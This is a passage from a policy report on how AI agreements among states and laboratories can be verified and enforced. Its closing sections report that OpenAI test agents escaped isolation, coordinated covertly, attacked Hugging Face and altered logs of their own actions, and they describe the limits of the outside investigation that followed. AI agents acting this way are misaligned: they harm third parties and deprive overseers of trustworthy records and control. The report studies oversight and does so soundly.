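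The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June drew attention to this power. In July, MacCarthy called export control directives an effective "kill switch" and warned that American models might now disappear overnight for undisclosed reasons.

Cutting off access to a model is in some ways a better way to enforce an agreement than cutting off the supply of chips. A country keeps the chips it has already received, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a foreign user in minutes. A leader could therefore share the benefits of AI with an agreement's members, as O'Keefe proposes, and withdraw them from any member that cheated.

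But followers that have seen access disappear will look for something more dependable, and the obvious substitute is an open-weight model, often a Chinese one, which nobody can switch off. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. He doubts that the United States could now persuade other countries to boycott them. In Gruber's terms, a second supplier has improved the followers' position outside any American arrangement.

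China was moving towards similar controls. According to MacCarthy, it was preparing to require that its most capable models be closed, and had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance. He proposes that both countries test all models before release against standards set by a neutral body. American hosting services would refuse any foreign open model that failed. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. If it relied on the American one, Chinese developers' access to the American market would depend on an American gatekeeper, so the neutrality of the standards body would matter a great deal.

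An order against foreign users is aimed at rivals but also covers allies unless it exempts them. Whether shared testing between allies can last depends on whether such orders exempt allied governments and testing bodies, and on who decides the exemptions. If Washington grants exemptions case by case, it could also withdraw them, and an ally's testing body might then hesitate to publish an embarrassing result.

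### The network of testing institutes

The most settled arrangement between states is among friendly governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union declared that they would cooperate through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Their network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

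The members have mostly worked on how to test AI systems. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and learned that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents and the risks of leaked information, fraud and cyberattacks.

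These exercises required little from companies or governments. Anyone could download the models used in the first two, so companies didn't have to give testers special access or governments reveal secrets. The exercises are good evidence that institutes in different countries can learn to measure the same thing, which any later verification would need.

The network has outlasted the early enthusiasm of its leader, the United States. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it a new emphasis on national security and on resisting burdensome foreign regulation. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, and the United States remained a member.

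This is roughly what Keohane would predict, since the members still wanted the service after the founder lost interest in leading it. By the calculation above, two years of survival should raise an observer's belief that an arrangement is sturdy from 50 to 77 percent. Those two years were a somewhat harder test than the channel has faced because the government in Washington changed, although staying in the network requires so little that few governments would bother to leave.

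### A tester that needs permission

Britain's AISI has skill and money, but Britain has no large frontier industry, so almost all the models it tests have to come from abroad. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at nearly $90 million, about six times the $15 million they give for CAISI, its American counterpart. They also cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, according to which American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year and British developers released one. If CAISI tested all 59 American models, it would have about $250,000 for each.

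The British institute has no legal power to make a foreign company hand over a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the leading developers promised to let governments test models before release. A year later, the British and American institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. The arrangement has lasted because the companies find it useful, or at least would find it embarrassing to end. Either a company or the American government could end it, and a larger British budget would not prevent that.

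The joint assessment of Kimi K3 offers some reassurance that the two governments were still cooperating, since it included American models and appeared a month after the suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models. It is weaker evidence that AISI kept its own access, because the testing may have begun before June and CAISI could have run the American models itself.

Washington has a reason to keep the partnership because AISI can do work that CAISI, with its small budget, cannot afford. Under Ikenberry's theory, such an exchange could last because both sides gain from it. But AISI would lose more if it ended, since it would lose access to the models that matter most to its work, while the United States would lose a capable partner.

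AISI's dependence also limits its usefulness as a second opinion. It can independently check an American claim about an open-weight Chinese model, much as the Dutch government said it had confirmed the American finding on Russia's missile. But with a closed American model, it can report only on what the company lets it examine, so it could not assure a Chinese official that an American laboratory was keeping a promise.

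If American access ended, AISI could still test the best open-weight models. Judging by the lag it measured in July, it would be studying cyber dangers roughly half a year after they first appeared. That fallback depends partly on China, because if Beijing does require its most capable models to be closed, AISI will also need permission from Chinese companies.

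## What agreements among laboratories show so far

Almost everyone, including Britain's testing institute, needs a laboratory's permission to examine its unreleased models. Most safety arrangements among laboratories are therefore voluntary, and a laboratory that joins one still controls most of the evidence about whether it complies. In 2026 governments began to gain the power to demand some of that evidence.

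### Sharing warnings and admitting evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who misuse those models, and new capabilities that could endanger the public. The exchange is close to self-enforcing, because a member benefits from hearing about an attack it may face next and usually gives up little by describing one it has already suffered. But no member can demand a report from another, and because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much each member withholds.

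Admitting outside evaluators is riskier for a laboratory, since they may see its plans and mistakes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let such evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. This resembles Young's spontaneous order, because one company made a promise and its rival copied it without negotiating terms. Such an arrangement is quick to start but could end just as quickly, because if one company sent its evaluators home, the other would have less reason to keep its own.

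### The wording of the White House Accord

Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It fits on one page, and Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of it. The four layers are:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
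- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The Accord's wording is weaker than the list suggests. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the Accord with the agreements that an American committee negotiates with companies before it approves foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. According to the article, a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.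 The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

That criticism is largely right, but it leaves out a sentence near the end of the Accord, in which the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They have therefore promised the controls and audits, though not by any date or to any standard. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The Accord also doesn't name the auditors, and Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it prescribes no common method of testing.

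The companies have since accepted some dates. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
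| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These promises are much easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But the auditors may be in place a month before any minimum standards exist, and a board committee that meets in January will have little to review. The Accord's first meaningful audit is therefore unlikely until well into 2027.

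The companies will also choose and presumably pay their own auditors. Suppose a laboratory has a 10 percent chance of having a serious problem, and an honest auditor would report 80 percent of such problems and never raise a false alarm. A clean report should then lower the chance of a problem to about 2 percent. If the auditor suppressed half of what it found to keep its client, a clean report would lower the chance only to about 6 percent, and readers would not know which kind of auditor had written it.

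### How the law treats a voluntary promise

A public promise can have legal consequences even without a contract. Aalok Mehta, an AI researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, may act against unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company breaks a public promise, the FTC can treat the promise as a deception. Mehta knows of no other important way to enforce the Accord.

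This gives companies a reason to promise less. A laboratory that breaks a precise commitment takes a legal risk that one with no commitments avoids. Vague verbs offer similar protection, so the dates agreed in December may have helped enforcement more than the Accord itself did. The FTC is also investigating several leading AI companies and, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), is expected to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Such an investigation could reveal what a company knew about its own failings, although usually long after they occurred.

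Competition law may discourage laboratories from making the most demanding agreements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. The courts may reject these claims, but if they accept them, rival laboratories could not lawfully agree to slow down together. Even if every laboratory wanted to slow down, a government would have to require it.

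Smaller companies have had less say in setting rules and standards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories were unhappy with how the US government was handling its rules for frontier models. The Accord's standards will come from meetings of six large companies. If customers or legislators later adopt those standards, small laboratories will have to meet terms they had no part in writing, as weak states do in Gruber's account.

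### What governments can compel

The EU can demand much more than the FTC. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can ask for documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. It can also tell a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

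The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of the most capable models. They have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that this group includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which is ten times the maximum that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for training.

The EU can impose these rules without leading in capability or chips because laboratories want to sell to customers there. Its leverage is limited, since a laboratory could keep a model out of Europe if compliance cost more than the sales were worth. But the Act shows that a party without a frontier industry can gain a legal right to inspect laboratories in places that have one, and a follower in an international agreement would need that right.

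Part of the European system is still voluntary. In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers could sign to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act. A company that refused to sign the White House Accord, by contrast, would have had no new duties.

Illinois will require safety audits from 2028. Laboratories will not be able to cancel these audits as they can those in the Accord, although Congress could override the state. Crowell & Moring mentions new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which might help with auditors who want to please their clients. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation.

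| Arrangement | What laboratories do | Who can hold them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Warn one another about threats and weaknesses | Only the members |
| Embedded evaluators | Let outsiders work inside the company | The FTC, if a broken promise deceives the public |
| White House Accord | Set up four layers of controls and audits | The FTC, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act | Provide documents, allow evaluations, reduce risks | The European Commission |
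| Illinois law | Undergo safety audits from 2028 | The state |

The compulsory arrangements are too new to show whether they last longer than voluntary ones. The AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, which matters for limits on development because the Commission might have no right to examine a system that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

### A promise to pause that depends on being ahead

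A laboratory can withdraw a voluntary promise without anyone else's consent. In September 2023, Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards its models need. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

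A good argument for this change is that if a laboratory stops alone, a less careful rival may take its place at the frontier. Stopping while far ahead is safer, because the laboratory can use the time to improve its safeguards and still be ahead when it resumes. Amodei applies the same reasoning to democracies.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anthropic considers a lead of three months significant and will pause only while it has one. If it is eight months ahead and its closest rival keeps advancing at a steady rate, it can pause for five months before its lead falls to three. If it is only two months ahead, it will not pause. If every laboratory follows the same rule and the best three are within two months of each other, none of the three will pause, even if they all think the next model is dangerous.

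Under such a rule, a wider lead makes restraint more likely, as the Institute for Progress would expect. But the rule restrains only the leader, so a laboratory in third place has no duty to stop even if its safeguards are the weakest. The leader also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, using what it knows about its own unreleased models and guesses about everyone else's. A rival that suspected the leader of understating its lead to avoid a pause could not check.

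Anthropic's original promise lasted about two and a half years. Its replacement requires a pause in fewer circumstances, so it will probably be easier to keep. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument, keeping it would therefore be weak evidence of cooperation. The FTC's power to act against deception would not have preserved the original promise, because a company that openly replaces a promise before breaking it has not deceived anyone about its future conduct.

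### What OpenAI showed its investigators

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and results.

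Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid except for free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

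OpenAI gave the investigators a great deal, but it decided what they could see.

| Subject | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main channel | All of the messages sent by other routes, which they think were a small minority |
| The agents' actions | About 1,300 records, including the agents' reasoning | Some missing passages, and any well-hidden alterations |
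| The model most involved | Records of what it did | The model itself, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted |
| OpenAI's own systems | Further data on request | The data at its source, and how far the agents had compromised the systems |
| OpenAI's response | Conversations with nine of its researchers | The quality of its investigation, its safeguards and its planned remedies |

Some of these limits came from the two sides' agreement of 29 July, which confined the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to a shared internal system that day, but the investigators had no mandate to confirm this. They also could not examine similar behaviour during training, which OpenAI said went back to May, or the continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

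The investigators overcame some of these limits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators pointed out in their drafts that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back twice and eventually gave them another 1,196 records, some of them duplicates, that matched a much simpler search. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one, a test that did not depend on OpenAI's word. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

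The investigators were less independent in what they published. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general terms of the engagement, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have needed to worry about future invitations. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, called for companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation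 Safety Board has after an accident.

The investigation also did not test OpenAI's reassurances. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. That may be true, but the public has only the company's word for it, because the investigators did not see the report before publication, and both its claims and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards were outside their remit.

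### What outsiders can discover for themselves

The attack might seem to show that a laboratory alone verifies its own conduct. OpenAI held the records and the model, and it decided who saw them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also had early evidence of trouble that outsiders learned about only later.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first report on 21 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that outside forensic specialists supported Hugging Face's work. OpenAI therefore could not have kept the attack secret, and anything it published had to be consistent with what Hugging Face already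 knew. Dubach records that OpenAI later updated its report to include limited use of four accounts on outside services.

An affected party can observe only the part of an incident that reaches it. Hugging Face could tell that someone had entered its systems, but it could hardly have known that the agents had been organising on OpenAI's servers for days before. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI, nobody outside would have had anything to report.

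Insiders can reveal events that harm no outsider, but they may take a long time. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. Executives told employees that April but did not announce the theft, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024, more than a year later. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated from the first day of a pause would have caught up within that time.

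Outside testers are faster than whistleblowers and can see more than an affected party, if the laboratory lets them in. METR's work suggests that they can also tell when a laboratory has given them too little to work with. Evaluators who worked inside a company all year would have more chances to do this than three people had in six days. This is the best argument for the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September. The Accord requires less, since an external auditor could comply with it by visiting occasionally.

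Even a laboratory that wants to be honest may not know everything that has happened on its own computers. METR found agents altering the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the records it examined. All the alterations it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The investigators also had to rely on AI systems to read most of the material, and one of these systems, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. A laboratory's AI agents may soon write much of the evidence about its conduct, and other AI agents may read it, which would make that evidence less reliable for the laboratory and everyone else.

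How much others must trust a laboratory to verify its own compliance therefore depends on what it has promised. It can hardly hide an attack on another company for long, but a secret training run that broke an agreed limit would have no victim to report it. Rivals would have to rely on employees willing to talk or on inspectors the laboratory could not send away.
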